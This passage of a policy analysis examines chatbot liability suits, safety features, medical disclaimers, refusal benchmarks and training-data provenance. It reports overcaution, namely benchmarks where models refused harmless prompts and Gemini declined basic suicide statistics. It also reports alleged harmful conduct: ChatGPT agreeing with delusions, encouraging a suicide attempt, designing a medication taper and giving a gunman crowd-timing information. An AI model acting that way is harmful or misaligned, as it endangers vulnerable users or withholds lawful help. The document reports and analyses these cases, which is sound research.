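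A San Francisco court coordinated 12 such cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. The families say OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt the company from product liability law but not from negligence claims.

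State governments have mostly sued over what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). Florida then asked for an order to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan.

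Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states also criticise guardrails that users can easily get round. This creates an awkward incentive to promise less, because a company that advertises a weak safeguard may be easier to sue for deception than one that promises nothing.

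The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued. State authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about guns, ammunition, and when and where he would find the most people (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a later filing covering three suits over the shooting, it argued that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A refusal would have been hard to design here, since a student who asks when the campus is busiest is nearly always harmless.

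Other plaintiffs are suing over health advice. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

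In the delusion cases, plaintiffs complain that ChatGPT agreed with beliefs it should have questioned. A man with bipolar disorder says it deepened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In April 2026 Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal case over a murder-suicide that followed conversations with ChatGPT about conspiracies (Courthouse News). The same month a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked because his ex-girlfriend said ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)).

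None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT's design is defective, but they show that the plaintiffs want much more than refusals. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, complains that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he said he was suicidal. A model that only refused to discuss suicide would not have done either of those things.

### What the companies changed, and when

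Several product changes came soon after lawsuits, but other pressures arrived at about the same time:

| Legal event | Product change | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: Garcia sues | Same week: Character.AI announces clearer disclaimers, a reminder after an hour's use and stricter settings for minors | News coverage of Setzer's death |
| 26 August 2025: the Raines sue | Same day: OpenAI describes planned safeguards. 29 September: it launches parental controls | A federal inquiry into companion chatbots and a Senate hearing, both in September |
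| May 2025: Garcia's case survives | 29 October 2025: Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November | A California law signed on 13 October; a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors, introduced on 28 October |
| Early 2026: suits against OpenAI are pending | 20 January 2026: OpenAI begins to roll out age prediction | The California law, in force since 1 January; OpenAI's plan to allow adult content |

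The parental controls have the clearest link to a lawsuit. OpenAI announced them a week after the Raines sued. They let parents limit when a teenager uses ChatGPT and get an alert if ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. But the suit also made Adam Raine's death international news, so it's unclear from the timing whether OpenAI acted out of fear of damages or embarrassment.

Publicity can be enough to make a company restrict its chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Within weeks Meta said it was training them not to discuss self-harm, suicide or romance with teenagers, though no family had yet won a chatbot injury case. Before any of these suits began, Anthropic already required Claude's users to be at least 18.

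Character.AI's ban is harder to attribute to a single cause. The company was facing several lawsuits and a possible federal ban when it stopped offering its main product to users under 18, who it said made up less than 10% of the total. California's SB 243, which covers chatbots designed to meet users' social needs, did not require it to go that far. The law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referrals to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexually explicit images. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

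New York has required a similar suicide-response procedure since November 2025. These laws give companies a reason to keep crisis referrals even if the families lose every case.

### Why medical warnings disappeared

Chatbots became less likely to give medical disclaimers between 2022 and 2025, even as more people used them for medical advice. If liability simply made companies more cautious, we would expect the opposite. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 health questions to models released in those years. They counted a disclaimer only if the model acknowledged that it was not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor was not enough. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 models to 0.97% for the 2025 models. For questions about medical images,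 such as X-rays and photographs of skin, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

The decline shows that the general risk of being sued was too weak to preserve the warnings. It came before the suits over health advice, so it doesn't show that lawsuits have no effect. Competition probably explains much of the change. Users find repeated disclaimers tiresome, and a developer that trains a model on users' preferences may remove disclaimers without deciding to. The models also became better at medicine, which made warnings seem less necessary. But a usually reliable model can be dangerous, because people stop checking its advice.

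Companies can also put warnings outside the answer itself, where they are less disruptive. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, the defamation case over the false embezzlement claim, partly because ChatGPT had warned users that it could be wrong. The journalist who asked about Walters had seen those warnings, and ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the document he linked to. He soon confirmed the claim was false and never published it. Cason also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, noting its efforts to reduce errors and to warn users about them.

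Under the ruling, a permanent notice below the chat box protects a company almost as much as a warning in each answer. But it is one trial judge's decision, about a reader who had good reason to doubt what he read. In a defamation case, a warning can defeat the claim by showing that nobody would have taken the statement as fact. It does much less in an injury case, where the user did rely on the answer. Courts also generally expect a manufacturer to remove a danger if it reasonably can, rather than just warn about it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely on what an ordinary customer would expect of a safe product, and a small-print notice that a homework assistant makes mistakes would lead few parents to expect it to discuss suicide methods.

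### From flat refusals to partial answers

Refusals of harmless requests have become rarer too. For a test called XSTest, Röttger and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Meta's Llama 2, with its standard safety instructions, fully refused 38% of them. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 refused 0.07% of harmless requests in its own tests, compared with 0.45% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. The two companies' results aren't comparable, since XSTest uses questions chosen to cause mistakes. Anthropic also decided what counted as harmless in its tests.

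Cui and colleagues (2024) generated 80,000 harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts for a test called OR-Bench, and found that models that refused a larger share of toxic requests usually refused a larger share of harmless ones too. Liability alone would push developers towards excessive refusal, just as it pushes web hosts towards over-blocking.

OpenAI tried to weaken this trade-off with GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Older training asked whether a request was acceptable, then rewarded either full help or a refusal. The new training judges the answer instead, and its basic score is

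reward = helpfulness × safety

with both measured from 0 to 1. Suppose someone asks how much current it takes to light a firework. Exact instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, giving 0.2. A polite refusal might score 0.1 and 1, giving 0.1. An answer that explains the general principle, leaves out the numbers and refers the user to the manufacturer's manual might score 0.6 and 0.95, giving 0.57. The model therefore learns to give the partial answer. Yuan and colleagues found that this made models more helpful and their remaining mistakes less severe, particularly for questions with both innocent and dangerous uses.

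A partial answer is a good response to a question about fireworks, but for suicide it is now part of the legal dispute. In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had once told its models to refuse discussions of self-harm, then replaced that rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a suicidal person needs a reply, but a jury may still see the change as removing a safeguard. A developer worried mainly about being accused of removing safeguards would keep its old refusal rules even if clinicians thought them harmful.

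### The cost of turning people away

Turning away someone in distress can do harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Some of them have nobody else to talk to at that moment, and a flat refusal may feel like another rejection.

The evidence that chatbots help such people is thin. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 said without being asked that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and it couldn't include anyone whose death the chatbot had contributed to. Caution in chatbots can also keep users from getting useful facts. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and found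 that Google's Gemini often declined to give even basic statistics.

Companies also have financial reasons to keep answering. Suppose a chatbot receives a million health questions, and ten of its answers injure someone. If one injury in 20 leads to a $1 million payment, the expected cost is $500,000, or 50 cents a question. If each refusal has a one-in-200 chance of losing a subscriber worth $240 a year, refusing costs $1.20 a question. The company will therefore answer unless more than 12% of the injuries lead to payments. This calculation leaves out the benefit to people who get good answers, because they rarely pay extra for them.

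OpenAI, for example, has expanded a risky use and attached a warning. In January 2026, with the Raine case pending, it launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records. It says the service is not meant for diagnosis or treatment.

Customers can also resist a safer design. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a warmer companion, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. The families suing OpenAI describe that warmth as a defect. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

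### Finding out who is a child

Age checks are commercially attractive because they let a company be cautious with teenagers without annoying everyone else. OpenAI's system estimates age from signals such as how old the account is, when the person uses it and what age they gave. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the stricter settings for teenagers. An adult can remove these settings by submitting a selfie or identity document to an outside company.

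Such estimates can inconvenience many adults. Suppose 10% of a million users are under 18, and the system correctly identifies 90% of them but also misclassifies 5% of adults as children. It would restrict 90,000 children and 45,000 adults, so a third of the restricted accounts would belong to adults. Another 10,000 children would keep the adult version. Adults who want to correct the mistake have to give up some privacy. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to appeal an age decision.

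Age checks also can't protect adults. Of the eight cases in the original request to coordinate the suits against OpenAI, five were over deaths, including those of adults aged 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

The law has given companies a reason not to find out which users are children. California's strictest duties on companion chatbots apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so an operator that never asks may owe less. Another California law, AB 1043, should largely remove this incentive from 1 January 2027. It requires operating systems to collect the user's age during device setup and share an age range with apps that request it. App developers must request this age range, and the law treats them as knowing it once they receive it.

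Other rules require age checks. Australian industry codes have required them on some companion chatbots since March 2026. Meta's settlement with the states requires better age checks on its social media apps, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. Age checks could also bring in revenue. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults, but the company later postponed the plan.

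### How long each safeguard is likely to last

The four tests give different results for safeguards that people often discuss together. The last column shows a rough probability that each safeguard will be common among large chatbot providers in December 2031.

| Safeguard | Large sunk costs | Required by contracts or insurers | Earns its own money | Expected standard | Chance it is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
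| Refusing clearly dangerous requests | Some | Partly | Indirectly, through business customers' trust | Nearly | 97% |
| Flatly refusing sensitive but lawful questions | No | No | No, it loses customers | No | 10% |
| A standing notice that the chatbot makes mistakes | No | No | No | Partly, after Walters | 90% |
| Disclaimers in at least a quarter of medical answers | No | No | No | No | 12% |
| Crisis referrals | Some | No | No | Yes, in some states | 95% |
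| Age prediction or verification | Yes | Partly, by app stores | Possibly, through adult content | Increasingly | 88% |

Refusals of clearly dangerous requests, like safety filters, would very probably survive without lawsuits, so their survival would be poor evidence of lock-in. Standing notices should last mostly because they cost almost nothing. Age checks depend more on the law, and a court ruling that they violate adults' free speech or privacy could lower their chance of lasting to perhaps 65%.

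Medical disclaimers are the most uncertain case. If the pastor or the epileptic woman's parents win because ChatGPT failed to warn, developers could restore disclaimers within days, and the chance would rise to about 40%. If they win because the advice itself was faulty, developers would be more likely to make models ask about the user's medication, give partial answers and urgently refer the user to a doctor. Researchers can check the forecast by asking the leading models of 2031 the 500 questions used by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou.

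## Will tracking the origin of training data become permanent?

Data provenance, unlike filters and refusals, concerns what goes into a model. It is a record of where the training data came from and on what terms the developer obtained it. Users never see these records, so keeping them doesn't make the product worse, but people who sue the developer can also use them.

### What a provenance record contains

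For a printed book, a useful record might list the title, the ISBN (the number that identifies an edition), the seller, the date and the price. For a web page, it would list the address, the date the developer's software copied the page, and any instructions for AI companies on the site that day. A digital fingerprint of each file lets engineers recognise the file later, even if it has been renamed.

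A developer can extend the record at each later stage. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes Anthropic's stages. Engineers copied selected books from a central library, removed duplicates and page numbers, and converted the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model trains on. They chose different subsets of books for different models, so a complete record would also show which subset each model trained on. For AI agents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a longer chain, from the source data to the agent's action and its effect.

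These logs can prove that a document was in the training data, but not that it led to a particular answer. One natural way to define the influence of a document *d* on an answer *y* is

log P(*y* | *D*) − log P(*y* | *D* without *d*)

where *D* is the whole training set and P(*y* | *D*) is the probability that a model trained on it gives that answer. To measure this exactly for one document, the developer would have to train the model again without it. A large model may have learned from billions of documents.

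Even an exact measurement of a single article's influence could mislead. Suppose 1,000 news articles in the training data say that a bridge opened in 1932, and a model gives the right date 90% of the time. Removing any one article might lower that to 89.99%, so each would seem to have had almost no influence, even though removing all 1,000 might lower it to 5%.

Researchers can estimate how much a training passage influenced a model's answer without retraining the model. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that influence was usually spread over many passages. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' training data, offers a simpler tool, OLMoTrace, that searches the data for word-for-word matches with an answer. The search takes seconds, but a match shows only that the same words appear in the data.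 Tracing works best when an answer repeats a memorised passage, which most answers don't do.

### How the law came to turn on acquisition

Anthropic first collected books from pirate sites. In early 2021, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, and that June he downloaded at least five million copies from LibGen, a pirate library. Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another pirate library in 2022.

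Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", according to an internal document that Alsup quoted. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team bought millions of printed books instead, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted a contractor to scan between 500,000 and two million books in six months.

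The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. The following June, Judge Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use. Scanning the printed books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy Anthropic had bought. But Anthropic had no right to keep a permanent library of pirated copies, whether or not it trained on them. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, so Alsup did not have to rule on memorised output.

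Under this ruling, two identical files can have opposite legal status, and a developer may need a record of their origin to tell them apart.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement on 20 July 2026. It covers 482,460 works, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), which comes to $3,109 per work. The judge noted that this was about four times the statutory minimum, as the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports.

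Buying the books would have been far cheaper than settling. beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up's plan to scan and dispose of millions* quotes a Washington Post report that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars buying and cutting up millions of books within about a year. If it spent $50 million on two million books, each cost $25, and the settlement cost about 124 times as much per work. The $25 is a rough estimate because the exact figures are redacted and the total may leave out the scanning.

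The comparison also overstates the penalty per copy, because Anthropic had pirated more than seven million copies, many of which were duplicates or did not qualify for the settlement. The $1.5 billion comes to about $214 for each pirated copy. A developer that foresaw this cost would have expected to save money by buying books at $25 each if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than about 12%.

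The settlement also requires some tracing. Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two largest pirate libraries, along with any copies that originated from them, which it can do reliably only if it knows which copies those are. The authors gave up only claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed works up to 25 August 2025, so they can still sue over later conduct.

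### Did liability cause the switch to bought books?

The evidence that legal risk influenced Anthropic is fairly good, because the company cited legal reasons in an internal document rather than in a court argument. It also hired Turvey six months before Bartz sued, though authors had been suing OpenAI and Meta since the summer of 2023.

The main rival explanation is that developers buy books for the quality of their text. Saueurs reports that Anthropic's executives wanted books to teach Claude "how to write well", and 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reports that the company ISBNdb advertised old books to AI developers as free of AI-generated text. Quality explains why a developer would want books, but not why it would start paying for them when it already had seven million free copies. Some purchases may have filled gaps in the pirate collections, but legal risk still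 seems the best explanation for most of them.

Other companies now buy books in bulk too. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* used a tracking device hidden in a shipment to show that Amazon scans and destroys books at a warehouse in Las Vegas. Employees there scan each book's barcode or ISBN before its contents, according to a passage FlowingData quotes from the investigation. This first scan could give Amazon a record of each book at almost no extra cost, even if the scan's main purpose is to avoid buying the same title twice.

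### When a lawful source is not the main issue

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta had tried to license books but gave up because it was harder than expected, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. It downloaded them from pirate libraries instead. Chhabria treated the downloads as a step towards training, which he considered highly transformative, so the pirated source did not defeat Meta's fair use defence.

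Chhabria also found that the 13 authors offered too little evidence of harm. Publishers Weekly reports that he warned the ruling did not make Meta's training lawful. If higher courts adopt his approach to downloads, records of where training data came from will matter less in American copyright cases.

Meta still faces a claim over how it downloaded the books. It used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file normally also upload parts of it to others. Meta argues that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, according to Van der Sar in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) lists the hearing for 25 February 2027.

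The purpose of the copying decided the case against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that built a search engine to answer legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, often taking the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for the rival service Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the Third Circuit held on 29 September 2026 that this was not fair use, in the first American appeals court ruling on AI training. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the judges called the use "minimally transformative at best" because ROSS had used Westlaw's work to build a direct competitor.

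A receipt for a Westlaw subscription would not have answered that objection, so a provenance record needs to show what the developer may do with the material as well as where it came from. It should also cover contractors, since ROSS did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for its contractor's copying, as Montgomery-Reeves (2026) notes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*.

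The ruling may not apply to chatbots, because ROSS's system only retrieved existing text. The judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, but lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

### Records that help the other side

ROSS's training memos were also evidence against it. The trial judge compared them with 2,830 headnotes and found that ROSS had copied 2,243. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, he thought the memos looked more like the headnotes than like the court opinions the headnotes summarize. If ROSS had kept only the finished model, Westlaw's owner would have found the copying much harder to prove.

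Missing records can be just as damaging. Anthropic gave the authors a spreadsheet showing which data went into which models, then took it back during a dispute over it. A company that claims fair use has to prove it, so Judge Alsup held the gaps in the evidence against Anthropic.

Meta faces similar questions about data it no longer has. In October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to name everyone who decided to download the pirate libraries, and to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of data it later deleted, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). The month before, Meta had listed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. A judge said that seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

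Records help a developer in court only if it obtained enough of its data lawfully. Suppose good records raise its chance of defeating a claim from 70% to 95% if it obtained the work lawfully, but cut it from 60% to 10% if it pirated the work. Records then help overall as long as the developer pirated less than a third of the disputed works. We should therefore expect developers to keep careful records of new purchases and much poorer ones of data they collected before they worried about lawsuits. A developer also has to decide early whether to keep records, because American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects to be sued.

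The New York Times's case against OpenAI shows how extensive demands for records can be. The newspaper wanted to see whether ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversation logs that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In November Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

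These logs contain ChatGPT's outputs, not its training data, but the order to preserve them gives developers a reason to store less data of every kind. The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI never stored their conversations.

Doctors have a similar worry about medical AI. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 American physicians about a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs. The physicians wanted to correct its mistakes, partly to protect other doctors' patients, but did not know whether a ticked box or a written comment could become evidence in a malpractice case. If a patient did badly and sued, one said, "I don't know how this all goes down." Another would give the tool only text already in the patient's medical notes.

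The study can't show how often doctors would withhold feedback in practice, since nobody used a working tool and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. But it suggests that fear of liability can suppress records that would make a product safer. A developer could reduce this fear by telling doctors whether their feedback becomes part of the medical record.

### What disclosure laws have added

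A lawsuit gives a developer a reason to keep records but not to publish them. Two laws now require publication even if nobody sues:

| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose models | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use |
| Start date | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | January 2026 |
| What they publish | A summary on a standard form, including the web domains they copied most from | A general description of the datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted or licensed material |
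| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the act itself |

Neither law requires a list of individual works, so a novelist usually can't find out from these summaries whether a developer used her book. OpenAI's California statement, for instance, describes broad categories of data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the California law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

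Disclosure laws have probably produced more public documents, from more companies, than lawsuits have, but lawsuits have produced far more detail. The Bartz case alone produced more than 4,000 pages of filings and a searchable list of 482,460 works. Liability also seems the likelier reason for companies' private records, although nobody outside the companies can count them. Anthropic, for example, began cataloguing its printed books in 2024, before either disclosure duty applied.

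Independent audits suggest that the tracking of training data needed much improvement. Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined more than 1,800 public text datasets in 2023 and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and often misstated it for others. Developers who relied on those labels could have broken a licence without knowing it. The average score on Stanford University's transparency index, which rates large AI developers out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Harder questions explain some of the fall, but the lawsuits of those years did not make companies more open.

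The risk of bad publicity gives AI companies another reason to stay quiet, even about lawful purchases. According to Saueurs, Anthropic wrote of the book scanning in a planning document, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Fortune (2026) describes a bulk order sent to a bookseller that did not mention AI or say what the books were for. 404 Media reports that ISBNdb deleted its offer to source books for AI companies nine days after a critical article, then denied ever having bought or sold a book for training.

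### Opt-outs and licences

European law gives developers a reason to record when they copied a web page. Under the 2019 copyright directive, companies may copy lawfully accessible works for data analysis unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. Most sites use robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages each company's crawler (the software that copies pages) may visit. A site may allow copying in March and forbid it in April, so the date can determine whether a copy was lawful.

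Longpre and colleagues studied 14,000 web domains in 2024 and found that, within a year, sites had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. But robots.txt covers only the site that posts it, so it can't protect an article that someone has reposted elsewhere. It also has no effect on models that have already trained on the article. A federal judge in New York held in December 2025 that ignoring robots.txt does not amount to breaking a digital lock, which leaves the file with much less legal force in the United States.

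Licences provide clearer permission but cost much more. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 to use a book for three years, with half going to the author. At that rate, licensing the 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement for three years would cost $2.4 billion, which is more than the settlement. Buying used copies was far cheaper than either. If other courts follow Alsup, developers have good reason to buy training books second-hand, and authors earn nothing from those sales.

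Only rich companies can license training data on a large scale. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Developers with little money can use material that is out of copyright or openly licensed. In 2025 researchers led by EleutherAI, a non-profit group, released eight terabytes of such text. The small models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's small models from 2023, but much worse than the best models of 2025.

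More licensing of training data could make licences harder to avoid, as happened with music samples. The trial judge in the ROSS case counted harm to a potential market for training data against ROSS. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees from licensing training data, so whether licences become harder to avoid depends on which view higher courts adopt.

### Forecast to December 2031

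Private records of where training data came from do well on the four tests of persistence, while public records depend almost entirely on statutes. The percentages are rough estimates for large developers.

| Practice | Large sunk costs | Required by contracts or insurers | Earns its own money | Expected standard | Chance it is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private records of bought and licensed works | Some | Yes, for licensed works | Indirectly, through better training data | Partly, since Bartz | 95% |
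| Private logs of each web page copied | Some | No | Indirectly | Partly, in Europe | 80% |
| Following machine-readable opt-outs | No | Sometimes | No | Yes, in Europe | 80% |
| Public summaries by type of data | No | No | No | Yes, in the EU and California | 88% |
| Public lists of individual works | No | No | No | No | 6% |
| Tracing ordinary answers to training documents | No | No | No | No | 8% |

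Developers would have reasons to keep private records even if nobody could sue. Anthropic's engineers used its book catalogue to sort books by language and subject, and compared how different selections affected its models. A developer with a three-year licence also has to know which files to stop using when the licence ends. So if private records survive, that would be weak evidence of lock-in.

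Outsiders will learn about those records mainly through lawsuits, so a fair test is whether developers under court order in 2031 can name the source of nearly every book they acquired after 2025. If the Ninth Circuit adopted Chhabria's view that a pirated source doesn't matter when the training is fair use, the chance that developers keep records of bought and licensed works would fall only to about 88%, because licences would still require them. Public summaries are more vulnerable to legal change. If the EU and California repealed their laws, the chance that summaries remained common would drop to perhaps 30%.

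The TRAIN Act, a bill before Congress, could narrow the gap between private and public records. It would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records to find out whether it had used their work. If the developer did not comply, a court could presume copying. A developer without records would then be worse off than one with bad records, which would remove most of the incentive not to keep records.
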